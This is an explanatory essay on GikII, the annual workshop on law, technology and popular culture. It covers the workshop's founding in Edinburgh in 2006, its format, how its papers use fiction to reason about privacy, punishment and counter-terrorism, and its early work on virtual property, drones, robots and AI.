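# GikII: the workshop on law, technology and popular culture

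## What is GikII, and how did it begin?

GikII (pronounced "geeky") is a small academic workshop where lawyers, computer scientists and others use science fiction, games, comics and internet culture to think about the law of new technology. Lilian Edwards and Andrés Guadamuz, both specialists in internet law, organised the first one in Edinburgh in September 2006. The organisers call their subject "geek law", and they asked the first speakers to discuss whether it exists. The workshop has run almost every year since, usually hosted by a different university. As of April 2026, the latest edition listed on its home page was in Amsterdam in September 2025.

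### The name

The name GikII is a pun on "geek" and LII, short for legal information institute, a free online library of legal materials such as AustLII in Australia or BAILII in Britain and Ireland. The organisers explained the pun in the first call for papers, which is still online with the programme (GikII, 2006). They described geeks as the people who collected and shared knowledge on sites such as Wikipedia, "fellow travellers on the digital omnibus". (The man on the Clapham omnibus is English law's stock figure of the reasonable person.) The workshop would bring geeks together with LIIs, which the organisers called "invaluable on-line temples of legal knowledge".

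They also promised "many more bad puns to come", and GikII (2007) advertised the second workshop as "The Empire Strikes Back (Microsoft?)" and the third as "GikIII". Besides inspiring wordplay, the legal libraries had direct links to the workshop. The first programme included a talk by Roger Burton West on the inner workings of BAILII, and David Vaile, another speaker that year, is listed under AustLII on the 2007 programme. Organisers and hosts also write Gikii and GiKii, with no apparent pattern.

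### The Edinburgh centre behind it

GikII grew up around the SCRIPT Centre, Edinburgh Law School's research centre for intellectual property and technology law. The university set it up in 1998 as the Shepherd and Wedderburn Centre for Research in Intellectual Property and Technology. In 2002, with money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), it became the Scottish Research Centre for Studies in Intellectual Property and Technology Law. University of Edinburgh's *About the SCRIPT Centre* counts from the original centre in 1998, while GikII's *About us* gives the founding date as 1 April 2002, counting from the publicly funded one. Documents from around 2006 usually call it the AHRC Centre, after the funder.

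Burkhard Schafer, a legal theorist at Edinburgh, recalled the reasons for the centre some thirty years later in an interview for Masaryk University's *We can’t get rid of human nature*. He said that when he and his colleagues began, there was "no group of people who saw themselves as IT lawyers", and they wanted to bring together computer scientists and lawyers from different fields. GikII's first call for papers went out to much the same mix of people.

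### Two days in September 2006

The first GikII workshop took place on the Monday and Tuesday before a larger conference in Edinburgh. In a July blog post, *Computer Law Conference programme published*, Guadamuz (2006) announced that conference as the "VI Computer Law World Conference", due to run from Wednesday 6 to Friday 8 September. It appears in GikII's own programme as the "VIth World Computer Congress". These are evidently the same conference, and Guadamuz's name for it is the safer one to use, since he helped to organise it and its subject was law. He used nearly the same name on 6 September in *Announcements* (Guadamuz, 2006), where he called GikII "an awesome start" to the larger conference and told readers to take an organiser's praise "with a pinch of salt". The following year the organisers again timed GikII to go with a bigger event, holding it the day after a Society for Computers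 and Law workshop in London.

The venue was the Moot Court Room in Old College. The draft programme has 19 talks over a Monday afternoon and a full Tuesday, with four in the opening session and three in each of the other five. The opening session dealt with virtual worlds (persistent online environments, usually games, in which many users act through characters) and with virtual property, such as the swords and plots of land inside them that users treat and trade as their own. Of the other sessions, one covered copyright and openness, one cybercrime, and one privacy and identity. The remaining two, both headed "Cultural Property & IT Law", included most of the talks on fiction: Judith Rauhofer on Harry Potter and British counter-terrorism; Andrew Adams on *1984*, *V for Vendetta* and *Minority Report*; Nicholas Gervassis on fan fiction; and Jordan Hatcher on "fansubs", the subtitled copies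 of Japanese animation that fans make for each other.

Much of the rest could have come from any technology-law conference of the time. Andrea Glorioso spoke about the political economy of copyright licences, and Thomas Otter about the software industry's neglect of data protection, a talk that used Cinderella but didn't otherwise depend on a story. Titles are a poor guide to what people said, though. Guadamuz's blog post lists SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, among the topics, but there is no sign of it in any title on the draft programme.

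The speakers had dinner together on the Monday. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group, sponsored a reception on the Tuesday evening.

The organisers wrote in the call that they wanted to discuss "whether geek law exists", but they did not define the term. They listed topics they hoped to hear about (blogs, wikis, science fiction, computer games, online identities). As sample questions, they asked whether characters in the computer game *The Sims* should have a human right to private life, whether virtual worlds are good places to try out law reforms, and why law blogs do so well in the database of Technorati, a blog search engine. They said that the more "blue skies" the proposal, the better.

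A year later they answered that "by the end of the workshop we had created it". This is a joke, and there is no reason to treat it as a finding. The same is true of their claim that this was the first workshop in the world to bring law, technology and popular culture together. The claim appears in almost identical words in the 2007 announcement, in *About us*, and on the page of a later host, HIIG's *Gikii 2015 in Berlin* (2015), so it is one claim by the organisers that others have copied. The programme supports the more modest claim that nineteen people were willing to put their names to talks at such a workshop, and that several of them came back the next year.

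### Who founded it

Edwards and Guadamuz started GikII. The 2006 programme lists them as organisers, they were co-chairs in 2007, and *About us* names only them under "Organizers". HIIG, the Berlin internet research institute that hosted the 2015 meeting, also credits them with starting it.

Guadamuz was based at Edinburgh, and by 2007 he was co-director of the AHRC Centre. Edwards worked at Edinburgh from 1989 to 2006 and took up a chair in internet law at Southampton in 2006, according to TechReg's *New editorial board member* (2025). She had been a founding co-director of the centre, and a passage in *About us*, evidently from before April 2007, describes her as an associate director "based at the University of Southampton". GikII therefore involved two universities almost from the start, although the AHRC Centre sponsored both of the first two workshops. Edwards is now an emerita professor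 at Newcastle, according to Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview* (2025), and TechReg still described her as a co-chair of GikII in January 2025.

Neither GikII's own pages nor Schafer's university profile names him as a co-founder of the workshop. He spoke in 2006 on whether the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles gets in the way of governing the internet. He chaired a session and co-wrote a talk in 2007, and was still presenting in 2014 and 2015. In his University of Edinburgh profile, *Professor Burkhard Schafer*, he describes himself as co-founder and director of the SCRIPT Centre, which may lead some readers to think he also co-founded GikII. However, the centre's own history lists four founding co-directors (Edwards, Graeme Laurie, Hector MacQueen and Charlotte Waelde) and includes Schafer only among the six who took over as co-directors in April 2007.

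Each year's host helps run the workshop. In 2013, for example, Edwards chaired the meeting with Dinusha Mendis, an academic at Bournemouth University, which hosted it. The university's *CIPPM/BU Law hosts 8th GikII Conference* (2013) calls that meeting the "beach edition".

### How the workshop runs

Guadamuz, who helped make GikII's rules, gave the clearest statement of them in *GIKII Conference Report* (2014), after that year's meeting at the University of Sussex. He described a strict cap on both papers and attendance, meant to keep the event small, and a ban on parallel sessions, so that everyone can hear and discuss every paper. Most academic conferences of any size run several sessions at once, and each speaker gets only part of the audience. The 2014 meeting had 30 papers and 65 attendees, so close to half the people present had come to speak, or more if co-authors travelled together.

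The proportion seems to have been deliberate from early on. In 2007 the organisers warned that they might close registration at 30 people and said they would give preference to those with a paper. There were 19 talks that day. The 2015 workshop in Berlin had 24 talks, and all 50 places were taken.

What has changed is how long anyone gets to speak. Dividing the session times on the programmes by the number of talks gives a rough measure, with questions included:

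| Workshop | Talks | Session minutes per talk |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh 2006 | 19 | 30–35 |
| London 2007 | 19 | about 20 |
| Berlin 2015 | 24 | about 22 |
| Amsterdam 2025 | 39 | 10 |

The 2007 workshop fitted as many talks into one day as the first had spread over two. The Amsterdam programme, which Gikii (2025) published in July, lists ten sessions, still one after another. The number of talks had doubled since Edinburgh, but the meeting still lasted about a day and a half and used one room, so the slots had to be shorter. This somewhat weakens Guadamuz's reasoning. Everyone can still hear every talk, but a speaker who uses all ten minutes leaves no time for questions, and the discussion presumably moves to the breaks, the dinner and the half hour for reflections at the end.

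The organisers want a style that is easier to achieve in a short talk than in a long one. In their call for papers, they asked for presentations of 10 to 12 minutes and wrote that the best ones "make you laugh, then make you think" (Gikii, 2024).

Attending costs nothing apart from the journey. In 2006 the organisers had no money for travel or accommodation but offered to help speakers look for some. In 2007 there was no fee, and lunch, coffee and the conference dinner were free. In the call from Gikii (2025), the Amsterdam hosts wrote, "As always, there is no conference or registration fee". They also arranged for people to take part remotely. The host and its sponsors pay for the event. They have included the AHRC Centre in the early years, the copyright research centre CREATe in 2014, and the Internet Archive, among others, in 2025. Guadamuz does not give cost as a reason for the cap on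 numbers, but a host providing free meals has an obvious interest in knowing how many people will come.

Speakers do not have to write a full paper. According to the 2006 call, an abstract was enough, though speakers might be invited to publish afterwards. The abstract could be up to 500 words in 2007 and had to be between 150 and 250 in 2025. Trying out an idea that may not work therefore takes little effort, but many talks survive only as a title or a set of slides. Someone trying to find a 2013 paper for "a patron", presumably of a library, left a comment under *About us* and has had no reply.

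The best early account of what a GikII workshop was like is Open Rights Group's *GikII 2*, written the day after the 2007 meeting at University College London. *GikII 2* describes the focus on intellectual property and IT as typical of an academic conference, but not the "irreverent subject matter and rowdy audience". Ray Corrigan told the story of a sixth-century quarrel over the copying of a book, which involved warrior princes. Edwards and Ian Brown praised the privacy options that Facebook gave its users but criticised the default settings. Hatcher "stunned the audience" with the copyright law of tattoos. The account is friendly to the workshop. Open Rights Group had sponsored the reception the year before, and *GikII 2* encourages the group's supporters to consider signing up for the next meeting.

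The organisers advertised the second workshop with remarks by speakers from 2006. Schafer's was "Like a normal conference, only without all the boring papers". Adriaan de Groot, who had spoken on "Open Source Killer Robots", wrote that the trick was to "wrap up a serious law point in a weird and ...", and that he had failed because he didn't do law. He had talked about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that software does what its designers intend, and about proofs that certain things are impossible. The talk was well received anyway. Eight years later, a journalist attended the Sussex meeting for Technologist. The resulting article, *Rise of the geek lawyers*, describes an audience of mostly lawyers taking notes in a darkened seminar room while Edwards recommended the second Captain America film. It also says de Groot's 2006 talk was about the "legal ramifications" of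 building killer robots, although de Groot had said he didn't do law.

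## How does a GikII paper use fiction to reason about law?

De Groot's method was to wrap a serious legal point in something weird, and GikII papers use fiction in this way for several purposes. In some, the story tests an existing rule. In others, it makes a difficult idea easier to grasp, lets the speaker criticise a real policy through an invented one, or serves as evidence of what people fear about technology. The difference matters because a story can test a rule even if nobody believes the plot, but a claim about public fears needs evidence.

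Lawyers were reading novels for professional reasons long before GikII. In 1908 John Henry Wigmore, dean of Northwestern Law School in the United States, listed the novels that no lawyer could "afford to ignore". Contreras (2022), in *Science Fiction and the Law*, did the same for science fiction, while admitting that the genre has detractors. GikII speakers have discussed a wider range of fiction, including Disney films and cartoons.

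### Trying a rule on invented facts

Law teachers invent facts to test where a rule stops applying, and fiction can supply those facts. At the 2014 workshop, Schafer discussed Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail*, in which people can be tortured in a virtual hell. According to Technologist, he asked whether we are willing to do something similar now that implanting false memories, or erasing real ones, looks possible. Instead of imprisoning an offender, a state could make them experience the consequences of the crime virtually.

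Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading punishment without exception, is the obvious rule to apply here. In ordinary cases, imprisonment, lost years and suffering occur together. Banks's hell inflicts the suffering without the other two, so a lawyer has to decide which of the three Article 3 is about. A false memory is a harder case because the offender remembers an ordeal that never took place. This reasoning doesn't depend on virtual hells being likely.

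A scene in Philip K. Dick's *Ubik* can test contract law in much the same way. Lachlan Urquhart, a technology lawyer at Edinburgh, discusses it in *Future Law* (2020), a collection that Edwards, Schafer and Edina Harbinja edited. A door refuses to open until the hero pays it, as his contract requires, and threatens to sue when he starts unscrewing the hinges. Someone who thinks a contract term is unfair can normally refuse to pay and let a court decide, but this door enforces the term before a court can consider it. Urquhart then swaps the door for a smart fridge that limits how often it can be opened, as part of a government policy on obesity. The fridge also enforces its limit directly, though its owner may never have agreed to anything.

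### Disney princesses and the meaning of privacy

Paul Bernal, who teaches law at the University of East Anglia, spoke about Disney princesses at GikII in 2013 and 2014. His chapter *Privacy and Identity through the Eyes of Disney Princesses*, in the book *Future Law*, covers the eleven official princesses and several unofficial ones, including Princess Leia. The chapter has no pictures because Disney would not consider allowing them.

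Bernal uses the American scholar Alan Westin's definition of privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. He treats privacy and identity as two sides of a struggle for autonomy, the freedom to live as one wants. He uses magic to stand for technology, following Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.

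Bernal draws a recommendation for lawmakers from *Beauty and the Beast*. The Beast gives Belle a magic mirror so that she can see him while she is away. She shows it to her unwanted suitor, Gaston, who sees a monster and raises a mob. Bernal compares the mirror to a "backdoor", a deliberate way round encryption of the kind that some authorities want companies to build for them. He infers that access created for someone trustworthy can end up with someone who isn't, and that lawmakers should be wary of requiring it. The conclusion would stand without the film, since a key works for whoever holds it. But the film shows that even someone who loves the Beast can expose him, which is easy to forget in an argument about spies and hackers.

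He treats other princesses in a similar way, usually with some evidence from outside the film:

| Story | Legal idea | Bernal's inference | Support besides the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow White's stepmother finds her with a magic mirror | State surveillance | Powers given to a benign government pass to later, worse ones; the Evil Queen was the lawful sovereign | A general argument, applied to the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 |
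| Goblins hunting Sleeping Beauty keep looking for a baby; a quarrel between good fairies gives her away | Human error | Merely gathering data creates risk | Police in Northern Ireland accidentally gave private citizens' data to suspected paramilitaries in 2018 |
| Mulan joins the army as a man called Ping | Pseudonyms | Lawmakers should avoid "real name" rules and consider protecting pseudonyms | Facebook's real-name policy hit trans people particularly hard |
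| Cinderella's imposed role as a drudge keeps her from the ball | Profiling | People need protection from decisions based on a profile | EU data protection law already has rules on profiling |

These recommendations don't depend on the fairy tales, which are more useful for explaining what privacy is. Rapunzel, shut in a tower where the world can't see her, has no privacy in Westin's sense, because she has no say in whether she is hidden. She might still seem to have plenty under the definition given in 1890 by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who described privacy as a right to be let alone. The distinction is quite hard to explain in the abstract, but her example makes it obvious. Bernal concludes that forcing people to hide infringes their privacy just as much as forcing them to reveal themselves.

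Bernal also makes a larger claim that does depend on the stories. He argues that privacy is a perennial concern, whereas Vint Cerf, one of the internet's founders, suggested that it may be an anomaly, and Mark Zuckerberg said that it is no longer a social norm. Bernal's evidence is that privacy and identity are central to tales from many centuries and cultures. Some of the tales support him. The legend of Mulan is about fifteen hundred years old, and the Beast's mirror already appears in a French version from 1740. But by Bernal's own account, the plot of *Frozen* has almost nothing to do with the Hans Christian Andersen story behind it, *Brave* was a new story in 2012, and Disney gave Jasmine in *Aladdin* a much greater stake in autonomy than the original did. Those films may show what modern audiences care about, which is a fair answer to Zuckerberg, but they do little to rebut Cerf, who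 was talking about history.

Bernal's argument also fits its examples too easily. He finds privacy and identity issues in every princess he examines and takes this as a sign that the issues are important. But "autonomy" is broad enough to cover any heroine with a secret or an unwanted fiancé. The result would be more convincing if he had compared the princesses with another group of characters and found a difference.

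The chapter seems to have worked as an illustration for at least one reader outside academia. Eden wrote in *Book Review* that it "sounds daft, but it is an excellent way" to discuss the benefits of privacy. He skipped large chunks of other chapters that dealt with sub-clauses and old court cases.

Miranda Mowbray, a data scientist who has worked in industry, relies much less on her films. Her chapter, *Big Data Ethics*, proposes a code of practice for teams that analyse personal data on a very large scale. It pairs Darth Vader with another character played by David Prowse, the Green Cross Man, who helped children cross the road in British safety films of the 1970s. Mowbray would like big data to be more like the Green Cross Man. Most of the later sections open with a moment from *Star Wars*. For example, Vader's threat to alter a deal further introduces the principle that organisations should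 not use data for purposes incompatible with the original one.

This is a good way to remember the principle, but Mowbray argues for her code on other grounds, and the code would be the same without the Jedi. She would forbid some kinds of analysis even where people had consented, partly because informed consent is so hard to get. She cites a 2008 estimate that people would lose $781 billion a year in productivity if they read the privacy policy of every website they visited. She also points out that the analysis may harm people who were never asked.

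Other GikII speakers may have borrowed even less than this, taking a title from a work of fiction without using the work itself in the talk. Gikii (2010) lists a talk by Guadamuz on augmented reality called "We Can Tag It for You Wholesale", after a Philip K. Dick story, and one by Dinusha Mendis on copyright and Twitter that borrows from *Twelfth Night*.

### Harry Potter and counter-terrorism

Judith Rauhofer's 2006 talk dealt with policies the British government had already adopted. The published version, *Defence against the dark arts* (Rauhofer, 2007), compares them with the measures that J. K. Rowling's Ministry of Magic takes against the returning Lord Voldemort. Rauhofer calls Rowling's version a parody in the paper's title.

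Sciencebase's *Harry Potter and the Terrorist Threat*, which quotes Rauhofer, describes several parallels. The Ministry sends wizards a pamphlet of emergency advice, as the British government did to households in 2004. It locks up Stan Shunpike, a bus conductor, without trial because it suspects him of working for Voldemort, as Britain did with foreign terrorism suspects between 2001 and 2005. The Ministry also intercepts a family's post in the name of safety. Rauhofer considered most of the real measures unfair and unjustifiable.

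A parody has to come after its target, so the dates matter. The pamphlet appears in the sixth book, published in 2005, so that parallel holds up. Sciencebase places it in the fifth, from 2003, which would be a year too early. The detention parallel is harder to support because, as the international politics blog Duck of Minerva points out, arbitrary detention and wrongful imprisonment are already themes of *The Prisoner of Azkaban*, published in 1999. British readers at that time would have been more likely to think of Northern Ireland. In *Potterrorism*, Collins quotes the Slate critic Julia Turner, whose reading is the reverse of Rauhofer's. Turner thought Rowling was "using terrorism to make points about Harry".

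These doubts weaken a claim about what Rowling meant, but they weaken the criticism of the law much less, because the same objections to detention without trial apply whether or not she had it in mind. The novel helps the argument by letting readers form a view of the Ministry before anyone mentions the Home Office.

### Fiction as a sign of what people fear

Guadamuz's talk at the first workshop was about technophobia. He restated its argument in 2011 in *Technophobia as regulation*, a post on his blog TechnoLlama, after the European Court of Justice ruled that stem cell methods could not be patented. He hypothesises that during a period of hostility to technology, a society may ban an invention outright or discourage it indirectly by removing intellectual property protection. He adds that these swings in attitude show up in the speculative fiction of the time.

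Strictly speaking, this makes fiction a symptom, since a run of novels about mad scientists could reflect a fear without causing it. The stem cell ruling is also a weak test of the idea. Guadamuz names no novel or film from the years before it, accepts that the court considered other legal issues, and cites "the Tea Party, Creationism, and the Daily Mail" as his evidence that the age was technophobic. A proper test would date the swings in fiction first and then check whether patent law followed them.

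In *The Future's Already Here*, the introduction to *Future Law*, the three editors argue that popular culture expresses a society's enthusiasm and unease about technology and so shapes the demand for regulation. Their main example is a resolution on robotics that the European Parliament adopted in 2017, which mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In *Four tales of sci-fi and information law*, Helberger, Poort and Makhortykh (2020) note that the motion for that resolution included a paragraph explaining that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics must be read as addressed to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert them into machine code. These references show that the drafters had fiction in mind, but it is much harder to establish whether they would have proposed different rules without it.

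### The case for the method

*Future Law* is the closest thing to a GikII anthology. Edwards and colleagues write that it grew out of the workshop, draws on ideas aired there since 2006, and is the first published volume of such papers. They add that some papers were written for the book and that not every chapter centres on a story. Bernal gives the dates of his talks and Urquhart calls his chapter a "Gikii contribution", but the introduction doesn't separate old material from new in the other ten chapters. Eden thought some of the essays were only tangentially related to anything geeky. So the book is good evidence of what interested people around GikII but not a record of what they said there.

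The Parliament's resolution supports one of the editors' more specific arguments, that if the people who draft a law have a fictional picture in mind, a lawyer who recognises the picture is better placed to interpret and criticise the law. The editors' broader claim that the resolution confirms "the wisdom behind the Gikii conference series" is generous, since legislators can quote *Frankenstein* and still reason badly about robots.

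The editors also argue that an invented society lets lawyers imagine how a new law might work out. Fiction's distance from real events may leave more room for critical reflection than a current political dispute would. Putting an old concept in a strange setting can reveal its limits, and scholars have used Asimov's laws in this way to ask how far legal rules can be turned into computer code. The editors recommend fiction for teaching too, to give lawyers some grasp of technology and to make computer scientists think about regulation. They accept that it can also mislead academics, and can give the public false expectations that lead to premature or unhelpful laws.

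### Objections

A plot has to be exciting, so it is a poor guide to what is likely. Edwards and colleagues raise this problem themselves, writing that discussions of military robots keep returning to the Terminator although real autonomous weapons are far more likely to look like drones. They add that the image may distract people from duller developments such as intelligent landmines.

Mnookin and Re defend imagined legal futures in general in *Foreword*, which introduces a set of essays on the law in 2030. They expected some of the predictions to fail and were glad of it, since the purpose may be to urge a change of course or just to explore what is possible. That is enough to defend Schafer's virtual hell, but it doesn't help a speaker who moves from a story to a forecast. In 2014 Yung Shin Van Der Sype, from the university in Leuven, discussed Dave Eggers's *The Circle*, about a woman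 whose job at a technology company takes over her private life. "We are heading toward this kind of society," she told Technologist. A novel can't establish that. But she also noticed that none of Eggers's characters fight for privacy, though people in the real world do, and she wondered whether their voices were strong enough. Asking what the author has left out is a sensible precaution for anyone arguing from a novel.

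A story can also settle a legal question before the argument starts. Readers of Harry Potter have good reason to think Stan Shunpike is harmless, while a real minister has to decide what to do about a suspect without knowing whether he is dangerous. In Disney films, surveillance is mostly done by villains, so Bernal's princesses predictably teach us to distrust it. One of the editors of *Future Law* saw this effect in class after showing clips from the television drama *Humans*, which has lifelike robots in what looks like the present day. The clips encouraged students to favour giving robots legal personality (rights and duties of their own), even where ordinary commercial law might work just as well. The editors found the idea much less compelling once they thought of robots as intelligent hoovers.

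That comparison also suggests a remedy, which is to consider the same legal question through a second story that leans the other way. Both stories can come from the same books. Rauhofer used the oppressive Ministry in the Harry Potter novels, while the editors recall a popular GikII paper that compared state surveillance with the way Dumbledore, a watchful headmaster whom most readers trust, protects Hogwarts.

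Tranter (2007), in *Nomology, Ontology, and Phenomenology of Law and Technology*, defends the use of fiction more generally, arguing that writing about law and technology already contains speculative narratives and that science fiction can help lawyers think them through. On this view, lawyers who avoid novels still have a story about the future, but it is harder to see. I find this a persuasive reason to look at fiction, but it doesn't make any particular story fair, and a speaker with only ten minutes may present a favourite film without considering another.

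The most recent objection comes from GikII's own organisers, who complained in the 2024 call for papers that AI companies, instead of learning the lessons of dystopian films, were "actively and explicitly using them as blueprints for design". They presented this as a threat to the workshop's whole purpose and dared speakers to prove otherwise. The call is comic and names no company that has copied a particular film, so we can't infer much from it about how often this happens. The worry is still reasonable, because a detailed warning can also be used as a specification. It is especially awkward for Van Der Sype, who hoped that more software engineers would read novels like *The Circle* and think about law and ethics from the start.

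The introduction to *Future Law*, written four years earlier, offers the basis for an answer. Its editors wanted lawyers to look at fictional societies and ask how regulation could help to shape or prevent them, which doesn't depend on companies heeding the fiction's warnings. If a company does build the machine from the film, a regulator who has already thought through the film will be better prepared, and the company will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

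## What has GikII said about virtual worlds, robots and AI?

GikII's early scenarios are now old enough to compare with what later happened. The comparison works best for virtual property and drones, because the speakers' slides are still online. Only a title or one-line summary survives from several of the talks on robots and AI, so nobody can judge their arguments.

### Who owns a sword in a game?

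At the first workshop, Edwards spoke about virtual items that players of online games were already selling for real money. In *Bring Me the Head of Philip K Dick!* (Edwards, 2006), she gave the example of a space station in the game Entropia, which fetched £57,000 at auction in November 2005. She also cited the economist Edward Castronova's estimate that the market was worth $2.7 billion in 2006.

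Her slides set out the usual categories of property, and a game sword fits none of them well. Unlike land or a bicycle, it isn't tangible, because it exists only as data on the game company's servers. Intellectual property is the obvious intangible category, but the player didn't design the sword, and buying it doesn't transfer the copyright in its image. That leaves what English lawyers call a chose in action or thing in action, a right that its holder can enforce only by suing, such as a debt. A player's contractual rights against the game company might count as one.

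If so, everything depends on the contract, an end-user licence agreement that players must accept before they can play. The company writes it, and usually keeps the power to delete items and forbids players to sell them outside the game. Edwards described this control as the main practical concern and asked whether consumer protection rules on standard contracts should limit it. A contract also binds only the people who made it, which matters once an item changes hands. Edwards raised this point about the feedback scores of eBay sellers. If eBay's terms forbid a seller to transfer a score and the seller sells it anyway, she thought the effect on that sale would vary between legal systems.

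She was wary of a shortcut she summarised as "if value, then right". Established intellectual property has limits (patents expire, for example, and copyright law allows fair dealing), but rights that grew up around each new kind of valuable data would have none. She had in mind game items, reputations and the market in "zero-day exploits", code that takes advantage of software flaws. She asked whether the law should keep some things out of commerce altogether.

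English law recently answered part of this with the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which came into force on 2 December 2025. Yang (2025), in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, explains that digital assets had long been hard to fit into the common law's two categories of personal property, things in possession (physical objects) and things in action. Under the Act's one substantive provision, something is no longer excluded from being property merely because it falls outside both categories. IRIS Merlin, a European service that reports on media law, expected the Act to confirm that owners of digital assets have enforceable rights, with remedies such as damages. But the wording does not go that far, because the courts still have to decide which assets qualify. According to the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill* (2025), the Act extends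 only to England and Wales and Northern Ireland, so it does not apply in Scotland, where Edwards gave her talk.

Six weeks later the Court of Appeal dealt with a game item directly in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026). Lakeman worked for Jagex, the company behind the online game Old School RuneScape. Prosecutors allege that in 2018 he got into 68 players' accounts, took about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them for bitcoin and ordinary money. Jagex put their trading value at £543,123. Before any trial, a Crown Court judge ruled that gold pieces were not property and so could not be stolen. His main reason was that they were not "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of them didn't limit anyone else's, because the supply was infinite and new players could always earn more.

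The Court of Appeal disagreed. Like a paper clip, a gold piece is property even though its maker can produce identical ones without limit, and nobody else can use the one you have.

The judges then considered Jagex's contract terms, which describe the game's currency as a measurement of the player's licence and not the player's "own private property". They thought this ambivalent at best but didn't need to settle its meaning, because the law of theft has its own purposes. Taking illegal drugs from a dealer is theft, although no civil court would help the dealer get them back. In the same way, the terms could not stop the gold from being property under the Theft Act 1968, even if they left players with no civil rights in it.

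The prosecution had also argued that the licence agreement contained an implied term giving players exclusive control of what was in their accounts. The court rejected this, partly because Jagex could cap, withdraw or delete the gold. The criminal law therefore protects players against thieves, but contract law apparently gives them little protection against the company, whose power had worried Edwards. But the judges also said that gold pieces meet the usual civil tests for property, which may help a player who brings a civil case.

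The Supreme Court refused Lakeman permission to appeal in June 2026, according to *From loot to litigation* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin. The firm thinks the ruling supports the same conclusion as a March 2026 judgment from the EU's Court of Justice, which made sales of game currency for real money subject to VAT as a supply of services. But taxing the sale doesn't determine who owns the gold.

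The Dutch Supreme Court had reached the same conclusion in 2012, when it upheld the theft conviction of a player who had attacked a 13-year-old boy to make him hand over a RuneScape amulet and mask. The court thought it irrelevant that Jagex still owned them. In TechnoLlama's *If Runescape gold is property* (2026), Guadamuz welcomed the English decision as one that "brings us back to the legal debates of 2006".

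### Punishment in a virtual world

In 2014 Schafer asked whether a virtual world could replace a prison. His talk, "Surface detail – reflections on the virtualisation of punishment" (Gikii, 2014), seems not to have been published, but there are short summaries by Guadamuz and Technologist.

The talk took its title from Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*. According to Hibbert's (2012) review, many of the novel's societies have built simulated hells and sentence people to spend time in them. Defenders believe that a real threat keeps sinners in line, while other civilisations want to abolish the hells. But deterrence depends on people believing in the hell, so a government could get much of the benefit by advertising one and never sending anybody there.

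In the novel, minds can move into simulations and leave the body behind. Schafer seems to have changed this scenario by considering living offenders. That makes the problem much more immediate, because a state could try this with them without first learning how to copy a mind.

No country is known to punish people like this, which is the main reason the legal question remains open. In *Virtual Reality as Punishment*, a law-journal comment on the same idea, Moncada notes that virtual reality is already used in criminal justice. But using a headset in a prison is very different from Banks's hell.

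### Killer robots and hobby drones

After the third workshop, Guadamuz wrote on TechnoLlama that the killer robot had been the "iconic figure" of the first. Two talks had killer robots in their titles, his own on technophobia and Adriaan de Groot's "Open Source Killer Robots".

De Groot's title suggests the hard question of who is legally responsible for a weapon built from freely shared code. Suppose that a hundred volunteers write navigation software, a stranger adds a gun, and the machine shoots a passer-by. The stranger is the obvious person to blame but may be impossible to find. The volunteers will usually have released their work under a licence that disclaims liability. They couldn't have banned military use and still called the software open source, because the standard definition doesn't allow restrictions on use. Thomas Bolander, a Danish researcher whom Technologist interviewed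 for its article on the 2014 workshop, said that a robot that learns is no longer running the program it came with, so the manufacturer can blame the owner for teaching it badly.

It isn't clear that de Groot discussed any of this. Technologist reported that he had covered the legal side, but by his own account he talked about formal methods and didn't do law. GikII put him in a session on copyright and openness. Formal methods would matter to a different question, whether anyone can prove in advance what such a robot will do.

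Home-made military robots soon stopped sounding far-fetched. In 2009, destinyland's *Robot Warfare Going Open Source* quoted Peter Singer, who had written a book on robots in war, as saying that anyone could build a version of the Raven, a widely used military drone, for about $1,000.

Urquhart (2012) considered the same hobbyists in relation to privacy. The online community DIY Drones had 26,000 members, and people were sharing designs and open-source autopilots and building drones with smartphone components. Urquhart wondered whether personal drones would let citizens watch the authorities in return or just add to the surveillance. He called the technology's future "Unpredictable!" and ended with the Orvillecopter, a dead cat that a Dutch artist had turned into a drone.

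He was more sober about the law. He didn't think a single set of rules would work, and he went through the patchwork of existing ones: data protection, aviation licensing, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which introduced a new code of practice and a regulator for surveillance cameras. He learned from a freedom of information request that the Civil Aviation Authority had granted all 100 drone applications it had received, 98 of them as blanket licences for a year. He asked whether applicants should have to assess the effect on privacy first. This was a fair question, because an official who approves a year of flights at once can hardly know whom the drones will fly over.

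Britain still regulates drones through a patchwork of laws. Jackman and Hooper (2023) discuss aviation law, data protection, the surveillance camera commissioner, and the private claims a victim might bring for negligence, trespass, nuisance or misuse of private information. *Techno-legal geographies*, a focus-group study of lawyers from different specialisms, also found that the harms people do with drones go beyond aviation law. Urquhart had quoted the American scholar Ryan Calo's hope that drones would give society the "visceral jolt" it needed to modernise privacy law. That effect is harder to detect in Britain because the privacy rules that apply to drones there are mostly general.

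Governments have been slower to regulate autonomous weapons. They have discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade without producing a treaty, and they disagree about whether any rules should be binding. Even a binding treaty would probably apply to volunteer programmers only through national laws. The question in de Groot's title is therefore about as open as it was in 2006, although the machines are now much easier to build.

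### Terms of service for *Her*

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man called Theodore installs an AI operating system named Samantha. Sci-fi Interfaces' *OS1 as a product (5/8)* reviews her as a product. She can sort thousands of emails in an instant, but the reviewer counts falling in love with her user and then leaving him as serious failings.

Edina Harbinja's 2014 talk, "Putting Her in Legal Chains: Where are the OS Terms of Service?", tried to imagine what Theodore's contract might have contained, according to Guadamuz. He gives no examples and the published record does not include her terms, so we can only compare the film itself with current contracts and laws.

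Existing terms already deal with access to email. Under its terms of December 2025, users of the AI assistant Ohai (2025) who connect an email account authorise the company to access and analyse the contents of their messages. TinyHumans' *Terms & Conditions* (2026), which cover an assistant that works with the user's files and applications, promise that the service acts only on the user's requests and does not operate autonomously. Samantha could not keep that promise. Both companies sell help with tasks, so their terms offer little guidance on what a company should promise someone who falls in love with its product.

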